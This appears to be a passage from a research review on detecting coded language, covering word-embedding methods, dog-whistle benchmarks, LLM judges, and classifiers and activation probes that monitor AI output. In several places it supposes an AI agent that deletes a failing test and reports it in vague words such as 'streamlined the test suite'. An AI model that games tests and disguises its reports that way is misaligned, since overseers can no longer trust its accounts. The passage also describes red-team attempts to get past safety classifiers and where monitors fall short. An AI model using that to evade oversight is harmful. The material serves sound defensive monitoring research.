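More text helps, because software can compare many uses of a word instead of judging each sentence alone. A program called word2vec gives every word a vector, a list of perhaps 100 or 300 numbers, based on the words that occur near it. Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar vectors. The usual way to compare two vectors **a** and **b** is cosine similarity:

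cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|)

The program calculates **a** · **b** by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The length |**a**| is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the two words are close neighbours. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the similarity is 0.

Word2vec creates only one vector for each word, which blends all its uses and can obscure a rare coded one. *Detection of Compound-Type Dark Jargons Using Similar Words* (Hada, Sei and colleagues, 2023) traced two Japanese words that drug sellers adopted on Twitter. Neither "vegetable" nor "handcart" had a coded meaning in the paper's tweets from 2016. In its tweets from 2020, "handcart" referred to selling drugs in person in 1,163 of 1,472 tweets, but "vegetable" meant marijuana in only 894 of 35,490.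 A vector for "vegetable" based on all the 2020 tweets would mostly reflect food.

In *A Proposed Method for Detecting Crime-Inducing Dark Jargons in Microblogs* (2024), Hada, who works at Japan's National Police Agency, trains word2vec separately on suspect and ordinary text. For a given word, the software lists the words with the highest cosine similarity in each collection and compares the two lists. In ordinary text, the nearest neighbours of "vegetable" might be "carrot" and "soup". If its nearest neighbours in the suspect text are known drug terms, "vegetable" becomes a candidate code word.

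To build the suspect collection for the 2023 study, Hada and colleagues searched for known drug slang, listed the accounts that used it in posts about drug dealing, and gathered about a year of those accounts' tweets. The ordinary collection was a large body of Japanese social media and web text. The software examined about 21,000 words and returned 115 candidates. The researchers judged 74 to be code words, a precision of 64%. Of the rest, 20 were words that tend to accompany code words, 14 were fragments of longer code words, and 7 were unrelated. Hada and colleagues don't report recall, so it is unclear how many code words the software missed.

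The fragments appeared because written Japanese has no spaces. A program has to divide the text into words using a dictionary, and it splits names that the dictionary lacks, such as "gorilla glue", a type of cannabis. Hada and colleagues reduced the problem by joining pairs of words that were among each other's five nearest neighbours and occurred together at least twice. The software then found ten compound code words that an earlier version could not detect. English text has spaces, but a program that handles words one at a time also won't recognise a phrase as a code.

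Magu and Luo (2018), in *Determining Code Words in Euphemistic Hate Speech Using Word Embedding Networks*, looked for words in hateful tweets that lay unusually far from the vocabulary around them, rather than comparing one word's neighbours in two collections. They measured distance using vectors that word2vec had learned from news articles. The tweets came from late 2016, when users of 4chan and other sites were replacing the names of ethnic and other groups with words such as "Google", "Yahoo" and "Skype" to get past automated moderation.

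The researchers pretended to know only one of these codes, "skypes", and picked out 850 tweets that used it hatefully. They kept the nouns but removed openly negative words, very general or very specific words, and words already associated with antisemitism. Then they built a network by connecting words that occurred in the same tweet, and set each connection's length to the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the two words' news vectors. Finally, they ranked the words by eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for words connected to other high-scoring words. This suited the data because people who used one of the codes often used several in the same tweet.

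"Google" rose from tenth place in a ranking by simple frequency to first, "Yahoo" from 67th to third, and "car salesman", a code for liberals, from 232nd to fourth. "Butterfly" rose only from 459th to 215th. A further step picked out a cluster of ten words that included five of the ten code terms the researchers were looking for. Three of the other five had no vector in the news model, so the method could not have found them.

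Magu and Luo present this as an exploratory study, and people did much of the hard work. Someone had to read tweets containing "skypes" and separate the hateful ones from those about video calls. The study also tested only one starting word, which came from a campaign whose code words the researchers already knew.

### Words that could fill the same gap

Zhu and colleagues started their search from direct words. If people say "ice" where they could have said "methamphetamine", both words should fit the same sentences. The method needs a collection of text and a list of direct words for the subject, but no known euphemisms.

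The software collects every sentence that contains a target word and replaces that word with a gap. It then uses BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words, to predict what could fill each gap. The researchers had already trained BERT further on the text they wanted to search so that it would learn how people there use words.

Many sentences reveal little about the missing word. Almost anything could complete "Why is it so hard to find ___?", so the software keeps a sentence only if a target word is among BERT's five most likely guesses. From the remaining sentences *m*, it calculates a weight for every word *c* in BERT's vocabulary:

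w(c) = Σ h(c, m)

Here h(c, m) is the probability that BERT assigns to word *c* for the gap in sentence *m*, and Σ is the sum over all the sentences the software kept. The words with the highest weights become the candidates.

Suppose that Anna's colleagues are planning a surprise party and call it "the dentist" in messages that she might read. The targets are "party", "gift" and "trip". Before they agreed on the code, the colleagues had written three messages with the word "party":

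- Message A: "We hid the balloons for the ___ in the cupboard."
- Message B: "Who is bringing candles to the ___?"
- Message C: "I forgot about the ___."

BERT has also seen their later messages, which mention balloons and candles together with the dentist. The probabilities below are invented.

| Word in the gap | Message A | Message B | Message C | Weight from A and B | Weight from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
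| party | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.02 | target word | target word |
| dentist | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| celebration | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| meeting | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.41 |

In message C, BERT's five best guesses are "meeting", "deadline", "email", "password" and "invoice". None of them is a target, so the software discards the message. As a result, "dentist" comes first instead of "meeting". "Celebration" comes second, though it is just another word for a party and not a code.

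The software still has to work out what "dentist" stands for. It collects the sentences that contain the word, perhaps ten, and removes the word from each. A first classifier discards four that are about teeth. A second classifier, trained on sentences whose missing target word is known, chooses a target word for each of the other six. If it chooses "party" four times, "gift" once and "trip" once, the software reports a 67% probability that "dentist" means "party".

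Zhu and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million Reddit posts related to drugs and online black markets, 311,000 posts and examples about weapons, and 2.9 million posts from the social network Gab, which they searched for sexual euphemisms. They counted a candidate as correct if it appeared on an existing list. The list for drugs came from the U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration.

| Subject | Correct among the top 10 | Among the top 20 | Among the top 100 |
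|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 50% | 45% | 36% |
| Weapons | 40% | 45% | 20% |
| Sexuality | 70% | 40% | 19% |

Precision among the top ten drug candidates was 30% without the filter and 10% with word2vec alone. The true precision may be somewhat higher than the table shows, because the official lists are incomplete. When the researchers examined ten of the highest-ranked drug candidates that had been counted as wrong, they considered only five truly wrong. They couldn't measure recall, since some euphemisms on the lists never occurred in the posts and others might have occurred only in their ordinary sense. For example, "chicken" can mean methamphetamine, but a collection of posts may use it only for the bird.

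Identifying what the euphemisms meant was harder. The software's first choice was correct for 20% of the drug euphemisms, 33% of the weapon euphemisms and 32% of the sexual ones. Guessing at random among the 33 drugs would be correct 3% of the time. A moderator could use the software's choice only as a starting point.

The method did much worse in preliminary tests on hate speech, producing many false matches. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because "pot" stands for one particular drug, while people in that collection used racial slurs loosely and interchangeably with general swear words.

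### The search for new dog whistles

In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) tested discovery methods on dog whistles, which are often phrases. Their benchmark, FETCH!, gives a system a collection of posts and one-fifth of the dog whistles known to occur in it, and the system has to find the rest.

The benchmark uses three collections. The easiest has 16,000 Reddit posts, each with a dog whistle that the language model GPT-4 identified. The second has about 300,000 posts from Gab, where hate speech is common. The third has 7 million tweets, including a million that match a known dog whistle. Sasse and colleagues call this third collection realistic, but one tweet in seven is much more than a moderator would normally expect, even though some of the matches will be innocent.

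They score systems with F0.5, a relative of F1 that gives precision more weight in order to spare human reviewers:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

Recall here covers only the hidden dog whistles that occur in the collection. The researchers compared older methods with their own new method, EarShot. It converts every post into a vector and, for each post that contains a known dog whistle, finds the nearest other post. In one version, a language model lists the dog whistles it finds in these neighbouring posts. In the other, a classifier or language model discards the neighbouring posts that look harmless, and a keyword extractor then picks out the important terms from the rest.

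| Method | Reddit | Gab | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 5.9% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Masked-word method of Zhu and colleagues | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| EarShot, language model lists the terms | 23.3% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| EarShot, filter and keyword extractor | 14.6% | 5.7% | 4.6% |

The figures are each method's best F0.5 score. None is good, and those for Twitter are very low. On Twitter, the better version of EarShot had a precision of 10% and a recall of 1.5%, which is consistent with finding two of the 136 dog whistles in about 20 suggestions. The version that used a language model to list the terms had a recall of 60% but a precision of only 0.9%. At that rate, a reviewer would have to read roughly 8,700 suggestions to find 82 dog whistles.

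The masked-word method did far worse than in its original test. It can only suggest single items from the model's vocabulary, while many dog whistles are phrases. A later version that handles phrases did barely better, with a best score of 2.0%. The comparison is not entirely fair to the method, because Sasse and colleagues used models already adapted to social media instead of training one further on each collection. However, the method's weak results on hate speech had already suggested that it would struggle.

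Every system missed emoji dog whistles, and the systems struggled with phrases such as "Federal Reserve" that also have many ordinary uses. Recent terms were harder to find than old ones. The best systems usually returned well-known expressions, such as "illegal aliens", that a moderator would probably already know. Sasse and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen the benchmark's list of dog whistles during training, so they may have recalled some of the terms they found. For reproducibility, the study used language models with only 7 to 13 billion parameters. A larger model might do better, but it might also have memorised more of the list.

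### What the methods need before they can start

A method for discovering unknown codes can still depend on knowing something about them. The requirements differ a good deal:

| Method | Starting material | Does the code have to recur? | Source of ordinary usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence oddity (Fong and colleagues) | Ordinary and altered sentences for training | No | Web page counts |
| Word network (Magu and Luo) | Hand-picked tweets with one known code word | In practice, yes | Vectors trained on news |
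| Two collections (Hada and colleagues) | Known code words, to find suspect accounts | At least three times | General social media and web text |
| Gap filling (Zhu and colleagues) | Direct words for the subject | In practice, yes | BERT's general training |
| EarShot (Sasse and colleagues) | A list of known dog whistles | Not necessarily | The models' general training |

Gap filling has the advantage of starting from direct words, which are easier to obtain than code words. But the software learns from sentences in the collection that contain those direct words, so it has nothing to learn from if everyone avoids them. Zhu and colleagues remark that somebody who always writes "marijuana" on a drug forum might look like an undercover police officer.

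Starting from known code words also makes a search favour similar ones. In FETCH!, the starting terms and the hidden terms come from the same list, so the hidden terms are probably more like the starting terms than an unstudied group's vocabulary would be. A real search could therefore perform worse than the test suggests.

Software can find code words more easily when they recur, because it estimates vectors and probabilities from repeated use. Hada's software ignores any word that appears fewer than three times, and even three uses are too few for a reliable vector. A code word that two people use once and then drop would leave almost no data to analyze.

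A poorly chosen comparison text can also mislead. If the suspect text is chat messages and the ordinary text is encyclopedia articles, many words will have different neighbours just because people chat and write articles differently. When Zhu and colleagues tried CantReader, an earlier system that compares text from criminal marketplaces with other text, none of its first 20 candidate code words for drugs was correct. Its results changed a lot with its settings, and the researchers couldn't reproduce its published performance even after corresponding with its developers.

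### Code words in AI text

All of these studies used human writing, so we can only infer how well their methods would work on AI text. Detection based on sentence oddity would probably lose the most accuracy. Fong and colleagues swapped a word in a finished sentence and left the rest unchanged. A language model chooses each word to fit the ones before it, so if it used a code word, it would probably build a natural sentence around it. Fong and colleagues give a hard case in which "conditions" replaces "results" in "the results are quite poor", and even a human reader would struggle to notice anything wrong.

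Fluent writing could also reduce false alarms. About a third of the errors that Fong and colleagues examined came from original sentences that were ungrammatical or too short. AI text may contain fewer such sentences, which could make its ordinary sentences easier to rule out even if its coded ones are harder to spot. A test on AI text would be needed to determine whether the detector would do better or worse overall.

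Fluent writing is less of a problem for methods that look at the subject under discussion, because an intended reader still needs enough context to understand the message. Zhu and colleagues expect their method to be moderately resistant to evasion for that reason, although they had no suitable data to test this. In the earlier example of an agent that deletes a failing test, a reviewer could list "delete" and "disable" as targets and see which other words fill the same gaps in the log. The candidates might include "streamline", but they would certainly include "remove" and other plain synonyms, so a person would still have to read the entries.

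A developer can use an agent's records of routine work as ordinary text for comparison, but this will miss a code word that the agent uses everywhere. If the agent writes "streamlined" for every deletion, authorised or not, the word will appear near the same words in both collections. Comparing with text by people or a different model might expose the habit, but would also turn up many differences in style that have nothing to do with concealment.

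## How well do classifiers and language models recognise coded meaning in context?

After finding a code word, a detection system must still determine whether each message uses it in its coded sense. Simple classifiers rely on learned word patterns, while language-model judges use much more of the context. Both miss a lot of coded meaning, and the judges are better at detecting that a text is coded than at explaining what it means.

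### Why simple classifiers miss implied meaning

A simple classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as coded or harmless. One common type, logistic regression, gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a text and converts the total into a probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

Suppose a classifier for drug sales has learned weights of 1.1 for "selling", 0.3 for "snow", 1.6 for "grams", −0.8 for "clearing" and −0.9 for "driveway". It starts every text at −1.5, because most texts are harmless, and ignores words without a weight. "Selling snow, two grams left" then totals 1.5, which gives an 82% probability of a drug sale. "Clearing snow from the driveway" totals −2.9, which gives 5%. The classifier can therefore distinguish two uses of "snow", which a list containing only that word can't do. But if the sellers start offering "tickets for the mountain",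 and none of those words has a weight, the total stays at −1.5 and the probability at 18%.

More examples would fix that miss, but they help less when the meaning isn't in the words. If a stranger tells a shopkeeper, "Lovely shop. It would be a shame if it caught fire," the shopkeeper hears a threat, but an insurance agent could say the same words innocently.

Firoozfar and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on their 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, one using words and the other using short sequences of letters. They tested each classifier on posts with different source keywords from its training posts, so it couldn't succeed by memorising known codes. The better one reached a macro-F1 of 0.677. Two methods based on word vectors, which needed no labelled posts, did worse. One labelled 51.5% of the posts correctly, less than the 55.2% that a program would have got right by flagging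 nothing.

Classifiers built on neural language models such as BERT also use word order and the rest of the sentence. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* (2026), an article about a survey by Google researchers, reports that these classifiers could identify explicit slurs with reasonable accuracy but struggled with sarcasm, coded language and culture-specific abuse.

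Such classifiers did badly on AI text in an older test. In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) tested five detectors on replies by GPT-3.5-turbo, a model then offered by OpenAI. Human annotators had judged these replies toxic, though the replies generally contained no openly abusive words. The table gives the share of toxic texts that each detector missed, with two collections of human tweets for comparison.

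| Detector | Tweets with offensive keywords | Implicitly hateful tweets | Implicitly toxic AI replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Perspective API | 14.10% | 72.92% | 96.69% |
| OpenAI's Moderation | 73.20% | 74.64% | 96.69% |
| Classifier trained on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written hate speech | 14.40% | 42.14% | 75.14% |
| Classifier trained on BAD, a set of hostile chatbot conversations | 1.90% | 16.09% | 64.09% |
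| Davinci003, a language model used as a judge | 6.20% | 11.37% | 58.47% |

Four of the five detectors missed far more of the AI replies than of the openly offensive tweets. The exception, OpenAI's Moderation, also missed 73% of those tweets, so implied meaning can't be the main reason for its failures. Its definition of harm or its cut-off may have been stricter. Davinci003 caught nearly nine in ten of the implicitly hateful tweets but only about four in ten of the AI replies, so its good score on implicit human hate speech did not carry over to AI text.

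Retraining recovered much of the loss. Wen and colleagues collected 4,000 toxic AI replies with human labels, half from GPT-3.5-turbo and half from a second model, and trained a new classifier on these replies and BAD. It caught 82.3% of GPT-3.5-turbo's toxic replies, compared with 35.9% for the classifier trained on BAD alone. Recall on the BAD test data also rose slightly, from 75.2% to 78.2%. A version trained without the second model's replies caught 71.6% of them, but the two models write in similar ways, so this is an easy test of how well the training carries over to other models. The comparison gives recall but not precision, so the new classifier may also have raised more false alarms.

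### The same phrase, literal or euphemistic

Established euphemisms can be listed in advance, so a detector only has to determine which sense is meant. For example, "let go" means "dismissed" in "The airline let forty pilots go" but "released" in "The police let forty pilots go".

Lee, Feldman and Peng (2022), in *A Report on the Euphemisms Detection Shared Task*, describe the first shared task on detecting euphemisms, a competition in which teams tested their systems on the same data. The organisers took sentences containing "potentially euphemistic terms" from GloWbE, a collection of English web pages. Human annotators had marked each use as literal or euphemistic, and the systems had to make the same distinction. The terms are only potentially euphemistic because their sense depends on context and the euphemism treadmill changes it over time. *FEED PETs* (2023), a follow-up study, calls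 the results of BERT-based systems promising, but notes that the human annotators sometimes disagreed. *Turkish Delights* (2024), a study of Turkish euphemisms, cites a multilingual competition that followed in 2024.

Keh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2022) built *EUREKA* for the first competition. They corrected examples that seemed mislabelled and gathered more sentences from a large unlabelled collection. They also changed the model to give more weight to its representation of the phrase itself and to compare each sentence with similar ones. The better data helped more than the changes to the model. They conclude that a system can classify euphemistic terms with some accuracy if an earlier step has found the phrase.

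Finding the euphemistic phrase is hard too. In *Searching for PETs*, Lee, Gavidia and colleagues (2022) built a system that selects phrases related to sensitive topics and ranks them by their effect on the sentiment of the sentence. The right phrase was among its top two candidates in 725 of 1,382 sentences, or 52%. Every test sentence contained a euphemism, so the test did not measure whether the system could recognise a sentence without one. A reviewer of an AI agent's reports has a harder task, because nobody supplies the phrase and most sentences are meant literally.

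### Giving a judge a list of mechanisms

A language-model judge can attempt the harder version without training on labelled posts. Firoozfar and colleagues gave their 2,000 posts to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4. Each model had to decide whether a post was coded, copy out the coded expressions and give their meanings.

The researchers used six prompts with the same four worked examples. One prompt had no classification of coding methods, four used classifications from earlier research, and the last used their own eleven mechanisms. The table gives the macro-F1 for deciding whether a post was coded.

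| Model | No classification | Worst earlier classification | Best earlier classification | Eleven mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.771 | 0.752 | 0.796 | 0.839 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.816 | 0.776 | 0.817 | 0.830 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.790 | 0.764 | 0.800 | 0.822 |

All three language models did much better than the trained classifiers with every prompt, and best with the eleven mechanisms. About 896 of the 2,000 posts were coded. With the eleven mechanisms, GPT-5.4 found roughly 150 more of these posts than with no classification, but raised about 36 more false alarms. Sonnet 4.6 found 75 more coded posts and raised 55 more false alarms. DeepSeek V4 found nearly 60 more, with no increase in false alarms.

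Even with the best prompt, GPT-5.4 missed 23% of the coded posts and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. The false flags matter more when coded posts are rare. If one post in a hundred were coded, the same rates would produce about 77 correct flags and 990 false ones in every 10,000 posts. Ordinary harmless posts may be easier to recognise, because the researchers selected many of the harmless posts in this test for containing possible code words. Even so, a person or a second detector would have to check the flags.

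Most of GPT-5.4's advantage came from Bluesky. The eleven mechanisms beat the best earlier classification by 0.121 macro-F1 on the 600 Bluesky posts, but by only 0.008 on the 1,400 TikTok captions. Developers working with other kinds of text could see a gain close to either figure, or a different result altogether.

Models sometimes scored lower with an incomplete classification than with none. Two of the four earlier classifications lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4, and three lowered the score of Sonnet 4.6, which Firoozfar and colleagues attribute to gaps in coverage. Of the posts that contained a cipher or another reversible code, GPT-5.4 flagged 59% with no classification, 32% with one drawn from self-censorship on TikTok, and 95% with the eleven mechanisms. The model may have treated the TikTok list as complete and disregarded whatever it left out.

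The researchers tested this explanation by removing one mechanism at a time from the prompt for GPT-5.4. Each removal lowered macro-F1 by 1.5 to 3.1 points. Removing switches of language or script lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, or about 48 posts, although only ten posts in the collection used that mechanism. Coverage therefore can't explain the whole effect, and the shorter prompt must also have changed the model's decisions about posts that didn't use the removed mechanism.

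Some mechanisms remained difficult even with the full list. These are GPT-5.4's results for seven of the eleven:

| Mechanism | Posts flagged with no classification | Posts flagged with eleven mechanisms | Expressions located with eleven mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed letters | 79.5% | 94.0% | 89.5% |
| Reversible rule | 58.7% | 95.2% | 44.9% |
| Metaphor or association | 73.3% | 93.3% | 68.0% |
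| Similar sound | 64.7% | 76.4% | 68.5% |
| Circumlocution | 65.2% | 76.3% | 58.5% |
| Abbreviation | 59.2% | 72.1% | 61.5% |
| Existing sign with a new meaning | 56.2% | 71.1% | 56.7% |

Signs such as "420", which depend entirely on convention, have the lowest figure in the middle column. Respellings are easy because the altered letters are visible. The figures somewhat favour the new classification, since the annotators sorted the expressions into its categories rather than those of the other classifications.

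The last column is usually much lower than the one before it. GPT-5.4 flagged almost every post with a reversible code but located fewer than half of the codes. It may have flagged a post because of another code in it, or copied out the wrong stretch of text. Across all mechanisms, the full list raised the share of coded expressions that GPT-5.4 located from 48% to 62%, but the share of its answers that were correct fell from 79% to 71%.

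The circumlocution row is the most relevant to an agent's reports because it covers softened and vague phrases such as "streamlined the test suite". GPT-5.4 located 58.5% of these expressions in human posts about sensitive subjects. Its recall could be quite different for a model's bland descriptions of its own work.

### Noticing a code and explaining it

A judge can flag the right text for the wrong reason. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) measured how often this might happen with dog whistles by having a model classify whether a sentence contained one, then identify it, then define its hidden meaning.

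Of the 100 sentences in the test, 50 contained a dog whistle, 25 used a known dog-whistle term innocently, and 25 contained no such term. The researchers also gave the task to 62 online workers, who chose the term and its meaning from lists of options. The table gives F1 scores in percent for models that had a few worked examples in the prompt.

| Judge | Says whether one is present | Identifies it | Defines it |
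|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 64.8 | 33.6 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.0 | 61.4 | 53.0 |
| Mixtral | 80.0 | 62.7 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4 | 87.4 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| Gemini | 88.3 | 76.0 | 73.5 |

Every judge did worse at each step. The models sometimes correctly labelled a sentence as containing a dog whistle but then picked out a different phrase that was provocative but not coded. A yes-or-no test would count that answer as correct.

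The models beat the online workers at all three steps, but the workers weren't experts, and dog whistles are meant to go unnoticed by the general public, so the result doesn't show that the models would beat a specialist in extremist language. The dog whistles also came from a published glossary, which may have been in the models' training data. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models perform.

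Kruk and colleagues then made the task easier by telling the model the term and its coded meaning. They gave it about ten sentences containing the term and asked it to separate the coded uses from the innocent ones. GPT-4 did best. To improve precision, the researchers repeated the question three or five times and kept only the answers that stayed the same. This worked well for GPT-4, but Gemini's results got much worse with more repetitions because its answers varied. The researchers used the method to pick out 16,550 likely coded examples from Reddit and the records of the U.S. Congress. A model prompted this way could sort the uses of each candidate term found by the discovery methods.

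The gap between noticing and understanding takes another form in Chinese writing, because many of its codes depend on sound. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) studies Google Maps reviews in which customers hide complaints from the businesses they review. The title comes from the Chinese for "not tasty", *bu hao chi*, which sounds like *bao chi* (literally "newspaper eat") when said quickly.

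They labelled 7,744 reviews, of which 900 were coded, and asked five models to detect the coded ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1, 0.78. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall, 92%, with a precision of 67%. Llama 3.1, a much smaller model, reached an F1 of only 0.46. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse when it had to name the type of code, with an F1 of about 0.5 or 0.6 for the common sound-based types. It reached 0.74 for ciphers, which are easy to recognise because they look like nonsense. The model could label a review as a cipher without decoding it, and the researchers couldn't decode these examples themselves.

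Wan and colleagues also tested whether the codes led models to misunderstand reviews. They had the models predict each customer's star rating and averaged the squared errors. For GPT-5-mini, this average was 0.52 on ordinary reviews and 0.68 on coded ones. It fell to 0.55 when the researchers replaced the codes with their meanings, so failure to decode seems to explain most of the difference. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the average was 0.47 on ordinary reviews, 0.80 on coded ones and 0.82 after decoding. Something else about the coded reviews, such as mixed opinions, must have caused the extra error.

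Firoozfar and colleagues tested their eleven mechanisms on Chinese with 800 reviews from the same collection, about half of them coded. The mechanisms again gave the best results, raising macro-F1 from 0.496 to 0.672 for GPT-5.4, from 0.708 to 0.807 for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.443 to 0.567 for DeepSeek V4. These scores are all lower than the English ones. Even with the full list of mechanisms, GPT-5.4 found only 42% of the coded reviews and DeepSeek V4 found 26%.

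The prompts may have caused part of the problem by limiting coded meaning to sensitive or moderated subjects. A model that followed them would ignore the most frequent code in the reviews, a playful spelling of the Chinese word for "of". With a broader definition, Wan and colleagues got 80% recall from the smaller GPT-5-mini. A judge's recall therefore depends on how coded meaning is defined in its prompt, though the definition may not account for the whole difference, because the two tests also used different examples and samples.

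Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, avoided that ambiguity by asking about the hidden meaning itself. They collected 500 comments from the Chinese platform RedNote in which users had replaced words with others that sound similar. Half of the comments were offensive, and the rest were mostly playful or contained typing errors. Because every comment contained a replacement, a model had to work out the original words to decide whether the comment was offensive.

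The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 of 0.672. 88% of the comments it flagged were offensive, but it flagged only 54% of the offensive comments. For GPT-4o, these figures were 95% and 44%. In one comment, the words literally mean "this building is sheltered from the wind" but sound like "this idiot has gone crazy". GPT-4o's explanation was that the sentence was a general description with no homophones.

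Asking ordinary models to reason step by step made them worse. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.597 to 0.533, and the other four models also scored lower. They reasoned about the literal sentence and never reached the hidden meaning. The two models designed to reason before answering, one of which was o3-mini, had the highest scores, so reasoning isn't always harmful. But ordinary models needed better evidence more than extra steps. When Guo and colleagues added a transcription of each comment in Pinyin, which spells Chinese sounds in Latin letters, GPT-4o's F1 rose to 0.651 and Qwen2.5-32B's rose from 0.627 to 0.668.

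A judge's explanation can help a reviewer check whether the judge found the right expression, but the explanation needs checking too. The survey that Help Net Security describes found that models sometimes give logical-sounding reasons that don't reflect how they reached a decision. The models' fluency also makes human moderators more likely to accept a wrong explanation.

### What the rest of the conversation adds

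Most of these tests gave the judge a single post, review or sentence, which may not be enough to recognise coded meaning. For example, nothing in the message "See you at the dentist at eight" indicates that Anna's colleagues are planning her party.

Coded language and metaphors can escape a classifier that sees only a model's response, but are easier to identify alongside the prompt, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes classifiers that Anthropic uses to keep its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another that read only the response. The researchers replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which reads the response together with the conversation that led to it. It checks the response repeatedly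 as the model writes, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

The researchers tested several systems by paying people to try to get past them and obtain detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted an approach as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it worked on more than five of the questions, with each answer containing at least half as much of the relevant detail as an unprotected model's answer.

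| System | Computing cost, with the earlier system as 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with activation probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the earlier system. This is encouraging but rests on only two cases. If both systems were equally strong and the attempts were independent, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur by chance about one time in four. The systems also protected different Claude models, though the researchers doubt this made much difference. The test covered every kind of attempt, so it didn't measure how much of the improvement came from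 recognising coded language.

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing because it used a larger model to read the responses. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a two-stage system, in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a larger classifier. The small classifier can be oversensitive because the larger one makes the final decision, so a false alarm in the first stage only adds some computing. This and other improvements cut computing by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, with about the same rate of vulnerabilities.

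Reviewers could use the same arrangement on an agent's log. A low-compute detector would scan every entry, and a language-model judge would assess the flagged ones in their wider context. But a word-based detector would miss the euphemisms that the judge is needed to catch.

### What a model's activations add

The final Anthropic system also uses information that isn't in the text. While a language model reads and writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, which the next layer uses. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues used is linear, so it works like the word-weight classifier above, but with activations in place of words:

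probability of harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(**w** · **a** + b)))

Here **a** is the list of activations at one point in the text, **w** is the list of weights the probe has learned, and b is a constant. The probe's score is **w** · **a** + b. The model already calculates the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an example model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

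Training such a probe raises a problem. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange may begin with several innocent paragraphs. If the training penalised the probe for giving those paragraphs a low score, it would learn to treat innocent openings as suspicious. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the points where the probe's score was highest:

weight at a point = e^score ÷ sum of e^score over all points

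With scores of −2, 0 and 3 at three points in a text, the weights are about 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%. The probe can therefore give the innocent opening of a harmful exchange a low score with almost no penalty, while a single high score in a harmless exchange brings a heavy penalty, which trains the probe to avoid false alarms. The researchers also averaged scores over 16 tokens at a time during training so that one odd token couldn't trigger a flag. Both changes improved the results, and the combination worked best.

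On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests, the probe did better than the small classifier from the two-stage system and almost as well as the larger one. It worked best when it used activations from all the model's layers. It was more likely than the separate classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests.

Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two separate classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the larger classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, which suggests that the probe detects evidence that reading the text alone would miss. In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier, and a weighted average of their scores determines the outcome.

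Anthropic ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, testers found one high-risk vulnerability but no approach that worked on all eight questions.

A probe could help detect coded meaning because a model that uses a harmless word in a harmful sense may represent that sense in its activations. The Anthropic results are consistent with this but don't test it, since the researchers gave no separate score for coded text. Their probe learned to recognise dangerous information about weapons, so it would need different training examples to recognise an agent's euphemism for a deleted test.

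Probes also require access to the model's activations. A developer can read these as its own model writes, but an outside reviewer with a stored log usually has only the text. The reviewer could run that text through an open model and probe its activations instead, but this would show how the open model represents the words, which may differ from what the original model represented when it wrote them.

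## How is coded material screened out of training data?

A judge is more likely to recognise a code when it can read the surrounding conversation, but training data seldom includes one because most of it consists of separate web pages. A developer who filters these pages usually has each page's text and address but doesn't know what else the author wrote. Mistakes are also hard to undo, because the model learns from every page left in, and developers can't recall copies of its weights (the learned numbers that determine what it writes) after publishing them.

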